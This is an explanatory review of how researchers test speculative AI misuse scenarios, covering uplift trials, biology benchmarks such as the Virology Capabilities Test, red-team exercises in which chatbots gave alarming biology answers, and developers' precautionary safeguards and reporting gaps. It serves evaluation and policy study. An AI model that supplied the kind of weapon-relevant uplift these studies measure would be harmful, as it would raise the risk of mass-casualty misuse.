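# Methods for empirically checking speculative AI misuse scenarios

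## What a misuse scenario claims and what could test it

A misuse scenario is a claim that some kind of person could use artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a stated harm. The best-known involve amateurs who build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, criminals who break into company networks, scammers who defraud the public, and propagandists who sway elections. Many are speculative because the harm has not yet happened as predicted, or because nobody can show that AI caused it. Companies and governments still have to act on them. In 2025, several AI developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed.

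### A chain of claims

The scenario "AI will help fraudsters" combines several claims, and the harm occurs only if all of them are true. Somebody must want to commit the fraud and try it. AI must help with something that person could not already do as well. Each step of the fraud must succeed, and the defences (spam filters, bank checks, the victim's own suspicion) must fail.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. An attempt's chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) lays out a cyberattack scenario this way, with the probability of each step conditional on the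 attacker having completed the earlier ones.

A hypothetical fraud illustrates the arithmetic. It has four steps. The message must reach the victim, the victim must believe it and then pay, and the bank must fail to stop the payment. Suppose each step succeeds half the time without AI.

| Invented case | Message arrives | Victim believes | Victim pays | Bank fails to stop it | Whole fraud | Compared with no AI |
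|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 1 |
| AI helps a lot with one step | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 11.25% | 1.8 times |
| AI helps somewhat with every step | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 24.01% | 3.84 times |

A researcher might test only whether the victim believes the message. In the second case, the result looks dramatic because the success rate for that step rises from 50% to 90%. Yet the chance of a completed fraud rises by only five percentage points, and nearly nine attempts in ten still fail. If the bank stopped 99 of every 100 payments, the same improvement would raise that chance from 0.125% to 0.225%. In the third case, the test finds a modest rise from 50% to 70%, which a small study could easily miss, although the chance of a completed fraud almost quadruples. A test of one step can therefore overstate or understate the danger, and the researcher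 can't tell which from that result alone.

AI can increase harm through the other factors in the multiplication even if the success rate stays the same. If a thousand fraudsters each make ten attempts a year, succeed 6.25% of the time and take $2,000 from each victim, they steal $1.25 million a year. If AI only lets them make twenty attempts each, they steal $2.5 million, but an experiment on success rates would find no change. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, therefore separate three effects of AI: more attacks succeed, attackers launch more of them, or attackers can target richer and better-defended victims. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, mostly from estimates rather than observed harm, and no single factor accounted for the increase in risk. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures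 for now.

Multiplying the percentages works only if each one describes people who have already completed the earlier steps. Suppose a fraud has four steps, and half of all fraudsters can complete every step while the other half can complete none. A researcher who tests each step separately on all of them will find 50% each time and may conclude that the fraud succeeds 6.25% of the time, when it actually succeeds half the time. Splitting a scenario into narrower steps makes each step easier to estimate, but, as Murray and colleagues point out, a list of specific steps will leave out some routes that a real attacker might take.

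### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually ordinary internet access. Their performance without the AI is the baseline. Researchers report uplift as a difference in success rates or as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. A rise from 50% to 90% is a difference of 40 percentage points and a risk ratio of 1.8. A rise from 1% to 3% has a larger risk ratio, 3, but a difference of only two percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

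Researchers and organizations use the term "uplift" inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some researchers apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute tied it to harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. The term also implies a gain, though some trials find none.

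Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what already exists without it. The idea became prominent in a dispute over open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much such models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. If a chatbot gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but the same information is on the open web, the accuracy alone is weak evidence of added risk.

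In the framework by Kapoor and colleagues, an analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that existed before the model. Next, the analyst presents evidence that the model adds risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six could not establish an added risk on their own, though Kapoor and colleagues did not call them wrong.

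Applying the framework can raise concern as well as reduce it. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for faked sexual images of real people. The first judgement applied to the models of that time. Two years later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that models had become better at finding such flaws and that developers had made more reports of attackers using their models.

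Estimates of how much risk a model adds depend heavily on the baseline, and companies do not agree on one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) lists four candidates: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) reduces the choice to whether the baseline already includes modern AI. If it does, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total risk keeps rising. For example, if five successive releases each raise the success rate of a fraud by a fifth over the previous one, the final rate is about 2.5 times the original.

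Anthropic and OpenAI argue for the moving baseline on the grounds that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, stricter ones on their own model may prevent little harm. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely verify what a rival's model can do or how well its safeguards work, and that some risks grow with the number of people using such models. A company deciding on one release may reasonably use the moving baseline to see what that release changes. But checking whether AI has made fraud easier requires a comparison with the world without AI, because otherwise the measured effect will shrink with every new model.

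### Three kinds of validity

A study can follow its plan perfectly and still fail to test the scenario. Methodologists classify such failures as problems of validity, and three kinds matter most here.

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to capture. A study of AI and fraud might ask volunteers to rate how convincing some messages are, but the scenario is about stolen money, and a message can earn high ratings without anybody paying. The problem is severe in research on weapons, because law and safety push researchers towards harmless stand-in tasks that need similar skills, and because publishing a realistic study could spread dangerous knowledge. The choice of task also limits what a negative result can show. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners, one of whom warned that finding no uplift on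 one route to a harm does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

A study has internal validity if it correctly shows whether the AI caused the difference in results. If volunteers choose whether to use a chatbot, the keener or more skilled ones may choose it, and they would have done better anyway. A randomized controlled trial addresses this by randomly assigning people to a group with AI or a group without it. The comparison can still be unreliable, for instance if people in the group without AI use it anyway.

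External validity is whether a study's result carries over to real attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that researchers cannot recruit terrorists for a study. They must therefore assume which of an attacker's traits matter and look for volunteers who share them. The result can underestimate or overestimate what real attackers could do, because a student paid by the hour may give up sooner than a determined criminal but may also be far better educated.

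Strength in one kind does not make up for weakness in another. A flawless trial with a badly chosen measure yields what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question".

### What "no significant difference" means

Suppose a trial gives 20 people an AI model and 20 others only the internet. Ten people without the model (50%) and 14 with it (70%) complete the task. Luck could produce that gap, since a few able people may land in the same group. A significance test calculates how often luck would produce a gap at least this large if the AI made no difference, which here is about one time in five. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when that figure is below one in twenty, so they would report "no significant difference" for this trial.

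That is far from showing that AI has no effect. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 studies. This trial's interval runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 50 points better, so the data are consistent with AI either slightly hindering people or doubling their success rate.

The trial was too small. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If AI raises the success rate from 50% to 70%, a trial with 20 people in each group will reach statistical significance only about one time in four. To reach the 80% power that researchers usually aim for, the trial would need roughly 93 people in each group. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial that split 110 people evenly into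 two groups would have a bit under a 60% chance of detecting this effect.

A null result from a large trial can rule out a large uplift for the task, model and people tested. With 1,000 people in each group and success rates of 50% without the model and 51% with it, the confidence interval runs from about 3 points worse to 5 points better. The upper end of the interval is therefore the first thing to check in a reported null result. Earlier studies of biological and chemical uplift provide only weak grounds for reassurance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they found small effects or none, mostly not statistically significant, and had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants.

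Large trials can mislead in the opposite way, by making a trivial effect statistically significant. Developers' safety frameworks therefore mostly require "material" uplift, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) interprets as an effect that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that an explicit model of the risk should determine what counts as uplift. In the invented fraud, for example, a rise from 50% to 70% looks small on one step, but the same rise on all four steps nearly quadruples the overall success rate.

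Methodologists also disagree about how strict the test should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes lowering the significance threshold for new causal claims from one in 20 to one in 200, on the ground that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That change would reduce the chance of detecting the effect in the trial with 93 people per group from 80% to about 50%. In misuse research, missing a real effect may be more dangerous than a false positive. The guidelines also recommend reporting the size of the effect with its interval and grading the strength of the evidence, which is more useful to someone deciding about safeguards than a yes or no.

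### Five kinds of evidence

Tests of the model alone examine what the AI can do. A benchmark scores it on a fixed set of questions or tasks, a cyber range lets it operate on a simulated network, and a red team plays the attacker to find out what it makes possible. Controlled comparisons of people measure how much better a group with the AI does than a group without it. Laboratory trials make that comparison in a wet lab, where participants handle real biological material and need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Expert elicitation collects and combines probability estimates from informed people, sometimes including superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts. Records of real misuse, such as incident reports and developers' accounts of users they have banned, document what attackers have done.

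These methods cover different parts of the chain. A benchmark usually tests a single step, and a trial with people usually tests a few. Forecasters can estimate every step, including how many people would attempt an attack, but they don't observe any of the steps. Incident records cover whole attacks, but only those that somebody noticed, and they rarely show whether the attack would have failed without AI.

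Murray and colleagues regard red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive evidence about a model. They still based their own estimates on benchmarks, because these are cheap to rerun on each new model, while the results of a trial with people apply to one model and soon go out of date.

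## The case for acting on tests of the model alone

A developer can run a benchmark before releasing a model and compare the score with those of older models. By contrast, when Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its safety policy, it said that stronger models were already available by the time a long laboratory trial ended. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. They found that benchmarks were the only tests in use whose results outsiders could easily compare across companies and over time. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

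Supporters of acting on these tests can argue that a model which cannot answer questions about a task is unlikely to help anyone carry it out, so a low score is a good reason to release the model with ordinary safeguards. A high score removes that reason, and the developer should then add protection while slower research goes on, even if the score doesn't prove the model is dangerous.

### Why failure tells more than success

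The argument depends on the test being easier than the real task. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a made-up example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill at solving such problems, because choosing an answer from a list is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A model that scores higher might have the skill and needs further testing.

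Failing a test can be much stronger evidence about whether a model is dangerous than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of every 1,000 models could really help a novice do harm, and that 190 of them would pass a certain test, along with 480 of the 800 harmless models. If a model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20% to 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 28%. Once the test has become so easy that every model passes, a pass leaves the estimate at 20%.

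Anthropic has applied the same reasoning to hacking challenges. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a critique of developers' published tests, quotes the company calling consistent success on them "likely a minimum requirement" for useful help with real attacks, since real systems are usually more complex and resist repeated attempts.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score badly on questions it could answer. The score also depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic once planned to give its model ten attempts in one evaluation, according to the same critique. A model that solves a task one time in five will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time, and a real attacker can keep trying. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the version history of its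 safety policy that some of its earlier tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, although it thought a serious underestimate unlikely.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to measuring practical laboratory skill than most biology benchmarks. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published the week the test was released, describes the design. Two research organizations, the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, developed 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists. Many questions include images, and many came from practical problems the virologists had met in their own experiments. The developers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine.

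The human baseline came from experts who answered questions from their own sub-fields that they had not written or reviewed. They could use the internet and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro better than 67%, and OpenAI's o3, the strongest model tested, better than 94%.

Models were also near or above expert level on other biology benchmarks that the commentary cites:

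| Benchmark | What it covers | Model's score | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in virology laboratories | o3: 44% | 22% |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy | Knowledge relevant to dangerous uses | o1: about 87% | 60% |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory instructions | o3: 78% | 79% |
| BioLP-bench | Errors in laboratory instructions (harder) | o4-mini: 34% | 38% |

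These scores date from spring 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger models. At that time models still had room to improve on the virology test, but Ho and Berg judged the other common biology benchmarks largely saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly and easily.

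The answer format of a test can change its conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes two versions of the virology test. OpenAI used an early set of questions and asked its models to pick a single answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so OpenAI's report showed no progress between them. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which a model must identify every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. It is harder partly because guessing helps less. With five options, a random guess finds a single right answer one time in five, but the right combination only one time in 31.

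Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative than the other common benchmarks because it targets tacit knowledge, but they still hesitate to infer uplift from multiple-choice questions. The experts' low scores are another reason for caution. Practicing virologists answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly on average, so the test evidently measures something other than the ability to do their job, and a model that outscores them may not be able to do it.

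The AI Frontiers commentary concludes, more worryingly, from the same comparison that some companies had set their thresholds for concern so high that practising virologists might fall below them, despite having the skills to cause serious harm. It also argues that if chatbots give hundreds of millions of people skills that only a few hundred leading virologists have had, the chance of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude. That estimate assumes that untrained users can turn a model's answers into competent work, an assumption that no benchmark tests.

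### Red teams without a comparison group

A red team can look for dangers that the writers of a benchmark did not think of. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-cited example, describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help non-experts cause a pandemic. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". They also wrote that the chatbots of the time could not take a non-expert through the whole process.

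Every group used a chatbot, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so we cannot tell from the results how much the chatbots added to what an hour of searching would have found. Soice and colleagues called the exercise qualitative and not rigorous, but they published it because they found the results worrying enough to justify preventive measures.

Whether the missing comparison matters depends on the claim. If a developer wants to know whether a model will give out certain information, one successful attempt is enough to show that it will, and the developer can fix the problem before release. Such a test needs neither a large sample nor a control group. But Soice and colleagues made a claim about access, which required knowing what people could already find. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made this criticism in a review of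 four biological red-team studies. The other three compared AI with the internet. Two found no statistically significant uplift, and the third, by Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" without enough detail for outsiders to assess it. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in all three.

### What developers leave out of their reports

Outsiders can use a test result only if they know how the developer obtained it. STREAM therefore lists 28 things, in six groups, that a developer should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. The first group covers the threat that a test is relevant to and the scores that would rule the danger in or out. A developer should also give an example question, explain the scoring, name the exact model, state which safeguards were active, and describe how the testers drew out the model's abilities. The remaining groups cover the uncertainty of the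 scores, the comparison with humans, and the interpretation of the results. For the interpretation, the developer should say what evidence would overturn its conclusion, how long its staff had to study the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote the standard after consulting 23 experts. They designed it to grade how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is. A company can score well with a bad test if it describes the test fully enough for readers to see the faults. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

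Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three appeared in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report printed an example question, gave full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or named concrete findings that would prove its conclusions wrong.

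Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. This showed that the model had improved, but not whether its abilities were worrying. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had answered the harder version of the virology test. Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but described it so briefly that readers could not tell whether it required reasoning or only recall.

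Ho and Berg found no published information on biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. They accept that secrecy can keep dangerous details from spreading, but some of the omitted details, such as the range of possible scores on a test, would not help an attacker. They also note that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work and delay.

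### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. The company intends these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Its policy required them if a model reached that threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it.

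Claude Opus 4 fell into the second category. Anthropic wrote, in a statement that Ho and Berg quote, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The evidence included benchmarks and a comparison of people with and without the model. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution", and that acting early let it refine the protections before it needed them. Anthropic reserved the right to relax them if further study showed that the model was below the threshold.

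OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. Under the threshold quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That date precedes ChatGPT, so the baseline does not rise with each new model. OpenAI said in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it lacked "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High anyway and called this "a precautionary approach".

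OpenAI had given its reason a month earlier, in a statement quoted in BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*. The company did not think it "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection was enough. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers.

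### The objection that the evidence is thin

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues argued that public concern went further than the science supported. They found that the available studies were few, often speculative, and vague about their methods. Most dealt with access to information, which is only an early step between intention and harm. They knew of no empirical study that connected better information from a chatbot to success at the later steps. They also reviewed AI tools built specifically for biology and found no known case of anyone using one to cause real-world harm.

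They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and asked researchers to analyse the whole chain, compare AI with existing tools, and pay more attention to models built for biology. They wrote that dismissing the danger "would be irresponsible", but they put the burden of proof on those who assert it, and introduced their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

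*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) argues that governments and developers must either show that a model does not meaningfully ease dangerous biology or strengthen its safeguards before wide release. One reason for this position is that developers may need months to build and test good filters, as AI Frontiers points out, so a company that waits for proof will leave a capable model unprotected while it builds them.

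Ho and Berg accept much of the sceptics' case but still defend Anthropic's decision. They agree that the existing tests are not strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, and that they largely miss the physical side of the work. But the tests cover a fair part of the process and models do well on them, so Ho and Berg consider the danger plausible and hard to rule out. Requiring regular physical trials before taking any precaution may also be too strict.

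The evidence needed to justify a precaution depends on its cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that safeguards cost $50 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. They are worth the money if the chance of such an attack is above 0.1% a year. An equally effective measure that costs a hundred times as much is worth it only if the chance is above 10%. Evidence too weak to tell 0.1% from 5% might therefore justify the first measure but could not justify the second.

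The 2025 safeguards were among the cheaper ones. Anthropic expected them to add only moderate computing costs and to wrongly block some questions, and later described the cost to the company as reasonable. With burdens this small, "we cannot rule it out" was a good enough reason to adopt them. Peppin and colleagues' verdict on the models of 2024 is dated, since later models score far higher, but their complaint that nobody had tested the whole chain also applies to a benchmark on which the model beats experts.

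### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Anthropic found this approach less useful for persuading others. In February 2026 it wrote that biology had entered a "zone of ambiguity", where its models did too well for it to argue that the risk was low, but their scores could not show that the risk was high. It had added safeguards to its own models anyway, but it admitted that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act. It also said that some of the stronger protections in its earlier policy might be impossible without their help.

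Anthropic's policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps the threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons and commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. A model reaches a second threshold, for new types of weapon, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline for this second threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

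The policy does not specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic says it cannot yet do so in detail. It recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. This keeps the burden of proof on the developer but leaves more to judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises that people had based important decisions on. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that the company would not follow.

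Because developers cannot show that their models are harmless, more now depends on safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. A company can also fail to apply them. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had run contractors' chats without its biological filters for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the total as 133 million chats.

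OpenAI has extended the precautionary rule to hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" capability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI based this judgment on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

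## The case for comparing people with and without the AI

A chatbot's dangerous answer may not make its user any more dangerous. The user might have found the same answer with a search engine, might misunderstand it, or might waste hours checking it. People who favour controlled trials therefore argue that a harmful answer proves little until somebody shows that the same person does worse without the AI.

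*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an experiment at RAND, an American policy research institute, in which teams of researchers played attackers and wrote plans, some with a chatbot and some without. The chatbots produced several alarming replies, which Mouton and colleagues called "unfortunate outputs", but these mostly matched what was already on the internet, and the teams with a chatbot wrote no better plans than the teams without one. A red team with no comparison group might have published the replies as its main finding. One team said it had got the information it needed from its chatbot, but graders gave its plan the lowest score of the 12 main teams.

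AI can make people worse at a task. Mouton and colleagues cite an experiment that compared consultants with and without AI. Using AI improved the quality of their work by more than 40% on tasks within its abilities, but made them 19% less likely to reach the right answer on tasks beyond its abilities. A benchmark has no user, so it cannot measure either effect.

A person can do a task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it, so a trial compares groups instead. If researchers assign the AI at random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, and the control group's results show roughly how the AI group would have performed without it.

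### How a trial works

Researchers begin by recruiting people who resemble the attacker in the scenario. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Amazon and Nemesys Insights invited more than 7,000 people. Over 2,000 registered, and staff checked each one against limits on education and experience. Participants in the biological part, for example, needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The trial ended with 527 usable participants.

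Researchers then choose at random who gets the AI. If participants differ in something likely to matter, such as experience with chatbots, researchers can sort them by it and randomize within each level, so that one group doesn't end up with most of the skilled users. People who work together have to be assigned together. RAND assigned whole teams, so its sample size for statistical purposes was the number of teams, not the number of people.

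The control group normally has ordinary internet access, but search engines now often answer with an AI summary, which can expose that group to AI as well. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues had the control group use a type of search that leaves the summary out.

Everybody works on the same task under the same time limit, and experts grade the results without knowing who had the AI. This blinding matters because a grader who expects AI to help may score AI-assisted plans more generously. In Amazon's trial, at least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or crime scored each plan, and another grader joined if their scores were too far apart. Blinding can still fail if graders recognize AI-assisted writing. Zhang and colleagues found that people with AI wrote answers about 38 words longer on average and used more step-by-step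 lists, which a grader might notice.

Finally, the researchers should set a rule for judging the result before they see any data. If a trial compares the groups on 20 unrelated measures and the AI has no effect on any of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one measure will pass the usual one-in-20 test for significance. If the researchers can choose afterwards which measure counts, they can nearly always find something to report, or dismiss an unwelcome result as too small to matter. Amazon's rule required a gain of at least 10% of the scale that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

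Researchers can prove that the rule came first by registering it, which means depositing a dated plan of the study and analysis before they collect data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that an independent party check that the registration was complete and predated the data. The reason it gives for this strictness is that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when retested with new data.

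### The first trials found little

Mouton and colleagues tested two chatbots that were available in summer 2023. Their 12 main teams had three members each, and every team had some relevant research experience. In each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet, a second also had chatbot A, and a third also had chatbot B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

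Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements, and scored them again. Mouton and colleagues then multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root. An attack fails if either half of it fails, so they used a method that gives a plan with scores of 5 and 1 a lower result (2.2) than a plan with two 3s (3).

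| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and chatbot A | Internet and chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than the teams without one. If the chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 64% of the time.

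Mouton and colleagues estimated that their trial could not detect a difference smaller than about one point. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the scores in the table runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. Amazon later set the minimum gain that matters at 10% of the scale, which would also be 0.8 points here. So the trial comes close to ruling out a gain of that size for those chatbots, although an interval based on 12 teams is rough and a single team could shift the result. One of the four control teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and it scored the lowest.

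Three extra teams used a chatbot on the third scenario. Two of them knew little about biology or chatbots, and they received the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The other had a lot of experience with chatbots and received the highest. Mouton and colleagues attribute the high score mainly to the team's own reading rather than its skill with AI. That team's plan also didn't go through the graders' discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. No comparable team worked without a chatbot, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots helped or hindered these three.

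The trial also tested the chatbots with their safeguards on. Chatbot A refused so many questions that its teams often went back to searching the web. This is a fair test of the product the public gets, but much weaker evidence of what the same model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time. Their comparison of the groups is too weak to establish that, but the scores lend it some support, since no plan, with or without AI, came near the satisfactory range on the graders' scale. Walsh (2024), in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the limitations of such studies, quotes a broader conclusion from the report's release that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". The trial was too small to show that, and Mouton and colleagues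 acknowledge in the report that their results could not disprove that a risk exists.

The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Some had only the internet and others also had GPT-4. OpenAI gave the experts a research version that refused less, which avoided one of RAND's problems. Compared with participants in the same group who had only the internet, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a 10-point scale for accuracy, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students.

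None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift". The experts seemed to gain more than the students. With only 50 experts and 50 students, the difference might be due to chance, but if it is real, people who already have some training are a concern too, not just the amateurs who are the usual worry. Several trials in 2025 and 2026 recruited trained biologists.

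### Later trials found larger gains

In 2025 Anthropic compared how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon with and without Claude Opus 4. The group with the model scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. The comparison contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter protections.

The ratio alone does not show how good the plans were, and Anthropic had reported that even the best plan in an earlier trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Sample size matters too, and Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier uplift trials for using as few as 8 to 10 people. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that companies often don't make clear in their reports whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a detailed plan.

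Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks instead of asking them for attack plans. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the questions over two months, switching between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, did the longer computer tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without. Participants with AI could use several leading 2025 models together, as a real attacker might, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

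According to the paper's summary, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of roughly 3.4. The effect is large by either measure, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, everyone had received a key scientific paper in advance, which may have removed the AI's advantage.

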